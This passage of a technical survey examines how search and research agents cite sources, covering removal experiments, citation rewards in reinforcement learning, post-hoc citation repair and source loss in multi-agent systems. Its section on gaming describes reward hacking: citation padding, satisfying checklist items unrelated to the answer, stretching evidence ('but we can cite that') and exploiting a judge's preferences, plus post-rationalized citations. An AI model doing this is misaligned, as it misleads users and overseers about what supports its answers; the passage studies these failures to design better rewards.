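|---|---|
| None | 19 of 25 |
| Removed the cited entities | 9 of 25 |
| Removed the same number of uncited ones at random | 21 of 25 |
| Removed everything except the cited entities | 17 of 25 |
| Removed the entities it had visited but not cited | 17 of 25 |

The random removals play the same role as the control for planting. They show that damage to the graph alone doesn't explain the fall from 19 to 9, so the agent's citations pointed to evidence it needed. The citations could still be incomplete, even when the agent had to submit its evidence before answering, a requirement that seems to guard against post-rationalization. A version of the agent with this requirement got 20 questions right with the full graph, but only 7 with just the entities it had cited. It had evidently used other parts of the graph to reach its answers, so a reader who saw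 only its citations couldn't have worked out how it got them.

Differences of one or two questions mean little in a sample of 25. Terrenzi and colleagues excluded questions the model could answer from memory, which also removed the main opportunity for post-rationalization. A test of whether correctness training changes how agents cite when they run their own searches would have to compare the same agent before and after training, on questions it could also answer from memory.

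## Training a model to cite by adding citations to the reward

An automatic check that grades citations in finished answers can also supply a reward during training. In 2024, before the current search agents existed, Huang, Hu and colleagues used this approach to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They gave separate rewards for answer content, citation recall and citation precision, and attached each citation reward to the sentence or citation that earned it. The trained model outperformed GPT-3.5 on ALCE's question sets.

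To add citations to a search agent's reward, developers have to decide what to score. The simplest check is format, meaning whether a citation points to a passage that exists. A stricter reward checks whether the cited passages support the claims, whether every claim that needs a citation has one, or whether any citations are redundant. The score can come from a comparison with marked passages, an entailment classifier or a judge model.

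The developer also has to combine the citation score with the score for the answer. Let $o$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $c$ be a citation score between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on citations. Adding the two gives $(1-\alpha)o + \alpha c$. Paying for citations only when the answer is right gives $(1-\alpha)o + \alpha oc$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the bridge question comes out like this:

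| Answer | Added | Only if right |
|---|---|---|
| 1931, cites the city archive | 1 | 1 |
| 1931, cites nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1932, cites the travel blog | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1932, cites nothing | 0 | 0 |

One reason to give the third answer some reward is that its citation lets the reader trace the wrong date to its source. Another is that a model may rarely be right on hard questions, so it would get little practice at citing under the second rule. But GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group. Suppose four of eight rollouts exceed the length limit and score 0, while the other four answer 1932 and cite the blog. If the citation score is added to the correctness score, each of the wrong answers gets an advantage of 1, the same as a right answer gets when half the group is right.

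### A checklist made from the question

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward the model for citations only when its answer is right. Their method, CaRR (citation-aware rubric rewards), uses artificial questions that contain many facts about unnamed people, places and things, and turns each fact into a checklist item.

Here is an invented question of this kind: "A composer was born in a river town. The engineer who designed the town's bridge also built a lighthouse. When did the bridge open?" Before training, a language model splits the question into five facts, with placeholders for the composer, town, bridge, engineer, lighthouse and year.

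During training, a judge model first looks for names in the final response and keeps a fact only if the response names everything in it. Software then gathers the text the agent saw from the pages it cites, including search snippets, and the judge decides whether this text supports each remaining fact. Finally, a program starts from the predicted answer and moves to every supported fact that mentions it, then to the other things those facts mention, and so on. Facts it can't reach this way don't count.

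Suppose two rollouts both answer 1931.

| Fact | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| The composer was born in the town | counts | supported, but not linked to the answer |
| The bridge is in the town | counts | no cited page says so |
| The engineer designed the bridge | counts | engineer not named |
| The engineer built the lighthouse | no cited page says so | engineer not named |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | counts | counts |

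Rollout B found a real composer from a real town, but nothing connects that town to the bridge. A's checklist score is 4/5 = 0.8, and B's is 1/5 = 0.2. CaRR divides each score by the highest in the group, so with $o_i$ for correctness and $r_i$ for the checklist score, the reward is

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,o_i + \alpha\,o_i\,\frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, A gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, and B gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775. If these two rollouts made up the whole group, A would have an advantage of 1 and B of −1. With a reward for correctness alone, both would get 1, and the model would learn nothing from them.

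If we add two rollouts with wrong answers, which score 0, the advantages become 1.23 for A, 0.73 for B and −0.98 for each wrong answer. Training then makes B more probable too, even though it is poorly sourced. The citation part of the reward therefore has most of its effect on questions that the model usually gets right.

Dividing by the highest score also makes the standard relative to the group. The best rollout earns the full reward if its answer is right, even if it satisfies only one fact in five.

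### What the combined reward changed

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 832 worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions. They trained one version of each model with the combined reward and another with a reward for correctness alone. To compare the versions' sourcing, they took questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, and kept only those that every version of the 30B model had answered correctly. The questions averaged 10.1 facts each.

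| 30B model | Pages cited | Facts with everything named | Facts supported | Facts supported and linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| After correctness reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| After combined reward | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The table includes only correct answers, so it measures sourcing separately from correctness. Training for correctness made sourcing worse. The combined reward reversed the decline, but the model still linked only about half of the facts to its answer. These questions were also easy by BrowseComp's standards, since the model solved only 12.2 percent of the benchmark before reinforcement learning.

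One training question shows the difference. It starts from a charity that raises money for three health organizations, goes through a hospital, a city and a bus station, and ends by asking who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The model with the correctness reward worked backward from the road, wrote in its reasoning that the city might be Ottawa, and gave the right answer with citations to two Wikipedia pages. The model with the combined reward identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and also cited pages for the charity, hospital and bus station.

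Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of checklist to reward the model and to measure its performance, which probably inflated the result. They compared the judge with a human, who agreed with 95.1 percent of its 164 verdicts on support. But those verdicts covered only ten rollouts, all from the model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether the judge was still reliable once a model had trained against it.

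Accuracy also improved. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across four search benchmarks, with each rollout limited to either 64,000 tokens (as in training) or 128,000 tokens.

| Model and limit | Before reinforcement learning | Correctness reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 64,000 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| 4B, 128,000 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| 30B, 64,000 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
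| 30B, 128,000 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

With the longer limit, the models trained for correctness did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents learning shortcuts. Under the correctness reward, the agents searched less and less as training went on. A few searches were enough for the training questions, but this habit left the agents unable to use the longer limit. Under the combined reward, the number of searches fell at first and then kept rising.

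The researchers also varied the recipe for the 4B model. These averages are for the longer limit.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 36.6 |
| Without the check that the response names everything | 34.3 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 32.4 |
| Without the check for a link to the answer | 31.9 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 30.8 |
| Correctness reward only | 28.7 |
| Citation credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

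Rewarding citations in wrong answers produced a worse model than leaving citations out of the reward, and a worse one than the model before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation as the one above for the four rollouts that answer 1932. Early in training, when right answers are rare and many rollouts run over the limit, wrong answers with good citations get positive advantages.

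Each row seems to be a single training run, so the order of the middle rows may change if the runs are repeated. The comparison also lacks a version whose checklist requires the agent to identify everything in the question but not to cite pages for it. That version would show how much of the gain comes from citing, because identifying the composer and the town is a way of checking the answer and could improve accuracy even without citations.

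### Reports that have no reference answer

CaRR needs a reference answer and a question that spells out its own facts, and a request for a research report has neither. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) handles such requests by scoring each report against a set of criteria. A language model writes the criteria after searching the web, and revises them during training by comparing the reports the agent produces. *DR Tulu* also adds a smaller reward for citations, which a judge model computes claim by claim.

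For a claim with citations, the judge reads all the cited text together. Recall is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and precision is 1 if the text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. For a claim without citations, precision is 1, and recall is 1 unless the judge decides that the claim needed a source. The claim's F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The reward is

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

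where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average over claims and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of cited passage numbers that exist.

The four-sentence bridge answer scored 0.5 for recall and 0.67 for precision on ALCE. Under this reward, its first two sentences have full support and each get an F1 of 1. The third, which is half right, has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The fourth, about the ferry, has no citation and scores 0. The average F1 is 0.67 and every cited passage number exists, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.8.

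For short answers, the 0.4 reward for valid citation numbers can give a model that finds no support a higher score for citing an irrelevant passage than for citing nothing. The miscited answer, which gives 1931 and cites the passage about the other bridge, has an F1 of 0 but still gets 0.4. The uncited answer gets 0 if the judge thinks the date needs a source. This incentive may help early in training, when the model is still learning to write citations, but I expect it to do harm later. A developer could easily remove it by rewarding format only when the passage gives some support.

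During reinforcement learning, the model's citation precision on a set of 100 scientific questions rose from 65.3 to 90.5 percent, and its citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6 percent. Answer precision, which measures how much of the answer is relevant, rose from 91.0 to 98.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged this test, while GPT-4.1 mini had been the judge in training, so the model had not merely learned to satisfy the training judge.

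It is less clear how much the citation reward contributed to this. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two at step 650 and switched the citation reward off in one branch. At step 1,300, the branch without the reward scored 86.7 on the scientific questions and the branch with it scored 86.4, on a measure that gives citations half the weight. None of their runs omitted the reward from the start. In their main run, they also turned it off after step 650, because the calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. Citation performance later dropped, and they turned the reward back on for the last 650 of 4,000 steps. A model that has learned to cite apparently continues to do so for a while without the reward, but its citation performance then declines.

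Good scores on individual claims also leave room for smoothing, which Singha Roy and colleagues found in most of DR Tulu's main conclusions.

### Evidence lists, reasoning and single statements

Three methods from 2025 reward different parts of the output. In *Towards Transparent RAG* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model lists the passages it will use before it reasons and answers. The method, TRACE, gives 1 point for the right format, 1 for an exact-match answer, and 1 for listing exactly the passages that human annotators marked as necessary. A list that includes some of them but isn't exact gets 0.5. The model gets another 10 points if all three scores are perfect.

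A right answer with an exact list of passages therefore gets a reward of 13, and a right answer with one passage too many gets 2.5. The model earns most of the reward only when both the answer and the evidence are right. The average evidence score for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 68.3 to 91.3 percent on HotpotQA, but only from 48.4 to 59.5 percent on MuSiQue, where questions need more passages.

Without the bonus, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 58.4 to 60.4 percent between steps 25 and 95 of training, while the evidence score fell from 86.2 to 13.6 percent. The evidence list was still worth as much as the answer, so the average reward on the test questions (the sum of the three scores) fell from about 2.4 to 1.6. Ren and colleagues conclude that the bonus stops the model from taking shortcuts, but a shortcut should raise the reward. This looks more like a training run that had gone wrong, or a model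 that had started to write its list in a form the scorer couldn't read.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward an agent's reasoning instead of its citations. Their method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the Search-R1 reward:

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}.$$

The first extra term tests whether the reasoning after a search uses the results properly. A 14-billion-parameter judge, trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores this. The second term tests whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it. Zhou and colleagues call both properties faithfulness, though neither test shows what the model relied on.

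Training with only the first term raised the share of reasoning steps that followed the search results from 60.8 to 69.7 percent on average over seven benchmarks. The same judge supplied the reward and measured this share. A reward for format alone seemed to lower the share. A published Search-R1 model whose training included such a reward scored 36.3 percent, because it often issued its next query without discussing the search results.

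VERITAS also adds its extra reward terms when the answer is wrong, apparently without the damage that Zhang and colleagues saw. The weights on these terms are small, and the training method matters too. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group with only wrong answers, a reward difference of 0.05 produces advantages as large as a difference of 1 would. VERITAS uses PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards within each question's group.

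The third method, Ground-GRPO, from *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025), scores individual statements. A statement gets 0.5 if it contains a reference answer. It then gains 0.5 if an entailment classifier accepts its citation and loses 0.5 if the classifier doesn't. "The bridge opened in 1931" gets 1 with a citation to the archive and 0 with a citation to passage 3, the same as a wrong date. This penalty is much harsher than CaRR's, which leaves a right answer with at least 0.7. A second stage of training adds a reward for declining to answer when the passages lack an answer. Across three question sets, citation scores rose by an average of 11.3 points for models that reason before answering and 16.4 points for models that answer directly.

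| Method | What earns the extra reward | Who or what checks it | Paid for wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRR | Facts with cited support, linked to the answer | Judge model | No |
| DR Tulu | Support, relevance and valid passage numbers | Judge model | No reference answer |
| TRACE | The exact list of necessary passages | Human annotations | Yes, except for the bonus |
| VERITAS | Reasoning that follows the search results | Small trained judge and string match | Yes |
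| Ground-GRPO | A supporting citation for a correct statement | Entailment classifier | No |

### How models game a citation reward

The simplest way for a model to exploit a citation reward is to cite everything. If the judge reads all the cited text together, each extra citation gives it another chance to find support. CaRR limits this by extracting at most 20 web addresses from a response, but the agents in the comparison above cited only about four pages, so a model could still add many more. DR Tulu's formula has no such limit. In the four-sentence answer, the first sentence unnecessarily cites the passage about the other bridge, and its F1 is still 1 because the cited text as a whole is relevant.

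TRACE penalizes padding most strictly, since a model that lists every passage loses half a point and the bonus. Its exact-match rule works because the datasets were designed so that only the marked passages lead to the answer. With ordinary search results, the rule would wrongly penalize a model for citing both the archive and the newspaper report for 1931. A developer could instead penalize only citations that add no support of their own, as ALCE's precision score does.

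An agent can also game the reward by satisfying parts of the checklist unrelated to the answer, as rollout B did with its composer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check for a connection to the answer, their agents learned to do this, and average accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

In long answers, a model can similarly gain reward by adding true, well-cited sentences that don't help the reader. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about when the United States broke away from England. The answer ends with a sentence on American troops in the Gulf War, and the cited passage is about that war. A model rewarded only for support would be rewarded for this sentence. FineRef trains the model to write an answer, label each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant to the question, and then write a corrected version. The answer gets a reward of 1 only if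 its citation F1 is at least 0.8 and its content also reaches a set standard. Otherwise it gets −1.

Copying is harder to rule out because a passage always supports a sentence copied from it. To address this, Shao and colleagues rely on their changing criteria. If the language model that writes the criteria detects reports full of copied text, it can add a criterion that lowers those reports' scores.

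The remaining danger is that the model learns what its judge will accept. One rollout that Zhang and colleagues present as a complete solution hints at this. The question describes a spy who blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. In its reasoning, the agent noticed that in its source a former acquaintance recognized him instead, and continued, "but we can cite that." The final response described the acquaintance accurately but treated the condition as met. The answer was right, and one example proves little, but a reward for meeting every condition encourages a model to stretch its evidence in this way.

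DR Tulu's training records provide broader evidence. A model that started reinforcement learning without any worked examples earned a higher reward than the main model but did far worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have been exploiting preferences of the training judge that other judges don't share, though they also mention differences between the training and benchmark criteria.

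A developer can't prevent all of this in advance. The best precaution is to have a different judge, preferably a person, check a sample of citations both before and after training. An agreement rate measured on the untrained model is weak evidence of the judge's reliability after training, because thousands of training steps will have rewarded the model for citations that the judge wrongly accepts.

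### Rewarding use as well as support

None of these rewards depends on whether the model relied on a passage. A model could answer 1931 from memory, find the archive entry afterwards, and still get the full reward from CaRR. TRACE makes this somewhat harder by requiring the evidence before the answer. But the graph-exploring agent that Terrenzi and colleagues tested also submitted its evidence first, and it still depended on information it hadn't listed.

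*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rewarding use. It turns the experiment of removing passages into a training signal. Let $C$ be all the text the model had to read, $E$ the part it cites, and $s$ its statement. The reward is the drop in log probability when the cited text is removed, plus the change when only the cited text remains:

$$\bigl[\log p(s \mid C) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E)\bigr] + \bigl[\log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C)\bigr] = \log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E).$$

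So a good citation is one that the model needs to make the statement and that is enough by itself. The method generates several possible citations for the same statement, scores them, and trains the model to prefer the best. It needs no judge or human labels, and it raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of cited answers from long documents.

Suppose the probability of "1931" is 0.92 with only the archive and 0.30 with everything except the archive. The reward for citing the archive is then ln(0.92 / 0.30) = 1.12. If the probability is 0.05 with only passage 3 and 0.90 without it, the reward for citing passage 3 is −2.89.

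The reward has the same weaknesses as the experiment. In the earlier example, the probability was 0.95 when either the archive or the newspaper report was present and 0.30 when neither was. Citing the archive alone therefore gets a reward of 0, although it is a good citation, while citing both gets ln(0.95 / 0.30) = 1.15. Citing every passage would score just as well, so SelfCite has to limit how much text a statement can cite. The reward is also weak for answers from memory, where a reward for use would be most valuable. The reported gain of 5.3 points measures support, so it doesn't show that the citations became more faithful.

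Khan and Bhuyan have proposed another signal, a penalty for citations that move when someone inserts a few matching words into the wrong passage. This would penalize citing by surface wording, which support rewards do not detect. CaRR, DR Tulu, TRACE, VERITAS, Ground-GRPO, FineRef and SelfCite do not use it. It would require at least one more generation for each citation tested, which takes a lot of compute for a search agent but a manageable amount for a model that answers from a fixed set of passages.

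### Whether better citations cost accuracy

The fairest test compares a citation reward with a correctness reward on the same model and data. In such comparisons, CaRR raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 8.0 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, TRACE averaged 56.3 percent exact match over three datasets, against 49.5 percent for a version rewarded only for format and correctness. TRACE also used a steadier penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may account for part of the difference. VERITAS raised the average from 43.1 to 44.7 percent. Three repeat runs gave 44.2 to 44.6 percent, so the gain is small but probably real.

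FineRef also improved both citation and answer scores. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations, it reached a citation F1 of 76.3 percent and an answer recall of 15.7 percent, compared with 73.1 and 13.1 percent for an earlier method that trains a model on its own well-cited answers. However, FineRef also lets the model revise its answer, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the reward did.

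The clearest losses come from Ground-GRPO. Sim and colleagues applied it to models that had already learned to write cited answers by imitating GPT-4. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Question set | Answer correctness, before | After | Citation score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 63.9 | 52.4 | 80.7 | 89.3 |
| QAMPARI | 56.6 | 44.0 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| ELI5 | 25.8 | 25.2 | 38.7 | 53.4 |

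On ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions, the model's citations improved but its correctness fell by 11.5 points. Sim and colleagues think the strict reward made models cautious, so they gave one or two safe answers when the passages contained more. They also point out that small changes in wording can make an answer fail an exact match. The model answered about as many questions as before, so it wasn't simply declining more often.

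On QAMPARI, where most questions have a list of answers, both scores fell. The model answered 50.5 percent of the questions, up from 29.5 percent, although the passages contained an answer to only 29.5 percent. The problem may therefore be the reward for declining to answer rather than the reward for citations. When Sim and colleagues started from reasoning models that hadn't been trained to imitate GPT-4, answer correctness rose by an average of 8.0 points.

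This pattern makes sense if citing helps accuracy when it forces the model to check its answer. CaRR's questions have many conditions that a wrong answer would fail, and TRACE's questions require facts from several passages. A short factual question that the model can already answer gives it little to check, so the citation reward mostly competes with the answer reward.

The timing of the reward also matters. Zhou and colleagues introduced theirs after the first pass through the training data and raised it gradually. When they applied it from the start, average accuracy was lower (43.3 percent instead of 44.7), but more reasoning steps followed the search results (76.6 percent instead of 69.7). They treat the early reward as a mistake because it lowered accuracy. But if a system's users have to retrace its reasoning, the closer match to the search results may be worth losing 1.4 points of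 accuracy.

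## Attaching citations without retraining the model

Developers who use a commercial model through an API usually can't change its weights, and many who have access to a model's weights lack the data or computing power to retrain it. They can still change the instructions, the order of the steps, the format of the passages the model receives, and what happens to a draft before anyone reads it.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

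In the simplest method, the model writes its answer and the passage numbers it cites in one pass. This adds only a few tokens, but no step checks that the citations are correct.

Citing afterwards takes more steps. The model first writes an answer without citations. Software then splits the answer into claims, scores every passage against each claim, and attaches the best match, or nothing if no passage scores high enough. In some versions, the model writes the draft from parametric memory, and the search for evidence starts only after that. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) calls this post-generation attribution.

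Adding citations after the answer is written is post-rationalization by design. If the model had the passages in its context when it wrote the answer, the citation may name the one it used, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared four methods of each kind on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all but one. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that add the same retrieval step. In the table, correctness is the F1 score, as a percentage, between the model's citations and the dataset's reference citations, so a good source outside the reference list counts as wrong. Coverage is the percentage of reference citations that appear in the response.

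| Dataset | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Citing after writing had higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. It took 2.8 to 10.1 seconds per question, compared with 3.0 to 6.5 for citing while writing. The trade-off was most extreme for another method, which reasons step by step and cites as it writes. On FEVER, all its citations were correct, but its coverage was only 27.2 percent.

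The trade-off is hard to interpret because the paper seems to define coverage and citation recall the same way, yet reports very different numbers for them. The same FEVER run had a recall of 88.1 percent. The paper also doesn't explain why, on ALCE, citing afterwards scored 88.1 percent for correctness without retrieval but 34.0 percent with it. The published prompt for the version without retrieval asks for the answer and the citations in a single response.

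Two library experts also judged 100 answers for each method and dataset. Every claim had proper support in 78 percent of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most. But those averages pool methods that differ in much more than when they add citations. The results better support another of their conclusions, that retrieval matters more than timing. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised correctness for citing while writing from 27.2 to 76.9 percent.

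### Repairing the citations in a draft

A developer can also combine the two by letting the model cite as it writes and then correcting its choices. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, describe doing this for a product at Amazon. They found that in answers from one large commercial model, about 80 percent of the facts that the cited source didn't support appeared in another retrieved document, so correcting the citation was enough.

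CiteFix scores each retrieved document $d_j$ against each claim $x_i$. If the model gave the claim two citations, the software replaces them with the two highest-scoring documents. One of the cheapest scores combines the number of words shared with the claim, $k$, and the document's relevance to the question $q$, $r$:

$$s_{ij} = 0.8\,k(x_i, d_j) + 0.2\,r(q, d_j).$$

This raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6 percent relative to the uncorrected answers, and nine claims in ten took 0.015 seconds or less. A similarity model fine-tuned for the task gained 13.7 percent but took up to 0.39 seconds. Asking a language model to choose the source gained 7 percent and took up to 1.6 seconds. The test had only 50 questions, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The word-matching method made citations worse for the model that cited best without help.

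CiteFix never removes a citation without replacing it. If the model invents a cost for the bridge and cites a source for it, CiteFix still attaches the closest passage, which may make the invented figure look better sourced than before. The auditing prompt in *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, avoids this by instructing a model to remove citations that don't support their claims, add missing ones, and leave a claim uncited if no source fits.

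The developer then has to decide what to do with unsupported claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three options on 916 answers, in which an automatic check had flagged 3,014 of 7,926 claims. Deleting the flagged claims left 62.0 percent of the original number. Replacing them with material from the sources where possible left 71.6 percent, and letting a model rewrite claims, subject to a final check, left 79.3 percent. Deletion is the safest option if the check is accurate, but if the check is too strict, deletion would remove many good claims.

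Some repairs improve only the citation score. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a fact-checking competition entry that uses fixed rules to correct malformed citations and add citations for files the text mentions but doesn't cite. The paper states that these rules raise the automatic citation scores without checking whether the cited files support the text.

### Attaching sources before the final text

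Another option is to collect sourced statements first and write the answer from them. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this in three stages. First, the model drafts a cited answer, and an entailment classifier discards every sentence that its citations don't support. Next, the model reads each passage separately, decides whether it is useful, and answers the question from that passage alone. The classifier checks these statements too, and the software labels each one that passes with its passage number. Finally, the model merges the remaining draft sentences and the labelled statements into one answer, keeping the labels.

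For the bridge, the archive would produce "It opened in 1931 [1]" and the travel blog "It opened in 1932 [2]". Each statement has a correct label because it came from a single passage, but the final stage still has to resolve the conflict.

With Llama-3-8B, average citation F1 over four question sets rose from 44.4 percent with ordinary prompting to 56.4 percent, while answer correctness fell from 26.2 to 25.6 percent. On ASQA, removing the classifier lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 percent, slightly below ordinary prompting, and barely changed correctness. The classifier's checks therefore account for most of the gain. ALCE uses the same classifier, TRUE, to score citations, which could inflate the method's scores. But when Qian and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 for the checks on 200 questions, citation F1 was 79.2 percent, close to the 80.1 percent with TRUE.

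The method takes a lot of computation. With five passages, it can need twelve model calls (one draft, five decisions about usefulness, five short answers and one merge), plus the classifier's checks. For all five models, its ELI5 answers were also less correct than those of the best alternative, perhaps because explanations depend on connections between passages.

### Writing from quotations

In quotation-first methods, the model selects exact spans of relevant source text before writing. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a 2024 method in which the model then writes using only those spans, so the software can trace each part of the answer to a span instead of a whole document. This uses more tokens than adding bracketed numbers, but makes it easier to find the evidence for a particular phrase.

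Quoting first lets a program confirm that the quotation is in the source by comparing strings. Because the quotation comes before the claim, it can also influence what the model writes, though, as with TRACE's evidence lists, nothing guarantees that it does.

GopherCite learned to quote through training. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) obtain exact quotations without retraining, although their method, FullCite, puts the quotation after the claim. They tried three ways to get the quotation. The first only prompts the model for a document number and an exact quotation. The second, constrained decoding, restricts the model's choice of each token so that a quotation can continue only with words that come next in the document. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the closest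 text in the cited document.

The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent, for naming the right document and for quoting the right span.

| Method | ASQA, document | ASQA, span | BioASQ, document | BioASQ, span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 |
| Matching afterwards | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 |

Finding the right document was much easier than finding the right sentence. Both corrections improved the choice of spans here, but on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, they made the other model tested, Gemma-3-12B, worse. (A span can also support a claim without being the one in the reference, so these scores probably understate support.)

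Strict rules can also leave many questions unanswered. The software retried up to three times when the model broke the format, but about 40 percent of ASQA questions still ended with a message that the documents couldn't answer them. Document order also mattered. On BioASQ, where each question came with five documents, 81.8 percent of citations went to the first two. A developer using small models like these should put the best passages first, or shuffle them and check whether the citations depend on position.

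### What a citation interface guarantees

Some companies build citation into their models' APIs, as Anthropic did in January 2025 with its Citations API. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the developer sends documents with the question, and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The model marks, in an internal format, the sentences each claim is based on. The software then converts each mark into a document number, a location and the quoted text. If the first document begins "The bridge opened in 1931.", a citation of that sentence would point to document 0, characters 0 to 26.

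Because the software copies the quotation from the document, the model can't misquote it or invent an address. Anthropic guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents" in an earlier version of its *Citations* page and makes the same promise in its sample code. The copied text doesn't count toward output tokens, so this costs less than having the model write quotations, though input costs rise slightly. For retrieval systems, developers can follow Anthropic's *Search results* and send each passage with its source and title, which then appear in the citation.

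A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong evidence. If another document begins "The railway bridge opened in 1937.", the model could cite that sentence for the claim that our bridge opened in 1931, and the citation would satisfy the guarantee. The pointer also doesn't show that the model drew the claim from the cited sentence. When the API launched, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic's new Citations API* (2025) that a model given documents may still answer from its training data.

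The interface doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim either. Developers who extract facts from documents have to check that each one has a value and a citation, and a prompt that asks only for JSON-formatted data may produce few citations or none. The model also reads a document's title and an optional field for background information, but it can't cite them. If a report's date appears only in its title, a claim about that date has no citable source.

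In its launch post, Anthropic (2025) reports that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15 percent over most custom systems in internal tests, but doesn't describe those tests. One customer, Endex, reported that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10 percent to zero. The design should bring that improvement, but the figure doesn't show how often the real sources supported the claims.

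### How research agents lose their sources

Agents that write research reports often divide the work among several models. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator directs them and writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by Eran Hirsch and colleagues, traces where this process loses sources in the three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026.

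The study distinguishes four errors. Suppose an orchestrator receives three notes on our bridge. The first gives the opening year, 1931, and cites the archive. The second gives the railway bridge's opening year, 1937, and cites a railway history. The third gives the construction time, four years, but has no citation.

| Sentence in the report | Error |
|---|---|
| The bridge cost twice the estimate. [archive] | Hallucination: no note supports it |
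| Construction took four years. [archive] | Uncited input reliance: the note had no source |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Uncited output: the orchestrator dropped the source |
| It opened six years before the railway bridge. [archive] | Insufficient citations: the railway history is missing |

To classify a sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) copies out every span in the component's input that supports it. If the spans don't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination. Otherwise, the software discards the spans that had no citation and tests for support again. If the sentence fails this test, it relied on uncited input. If it passes but has no citations of its own, the error is uncited output. If it has citations, the software keeps only the spans whose citations all appear in the sentence and tests for support once more. If the sentence fails this test, the error is insufficient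 citations.

This last test is stricter than a reader would be. If a note cites both the archive and a newspaper for 1931, and the report cites only the archive, the sentence can fail even though the archive alone supports it.

Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences per component for each of 20 questions. These are the percentages with an error:

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
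|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| Planner | 22.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Reporter (writes the first draft) | none | 61.6 | none |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher's extracts | 3.8 | 6.4 | not tested |

Components that worked on one document at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's searcher summarizes all the results of a query together. The systems also use models of different strengths, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and a small open model as researcher, while TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout.

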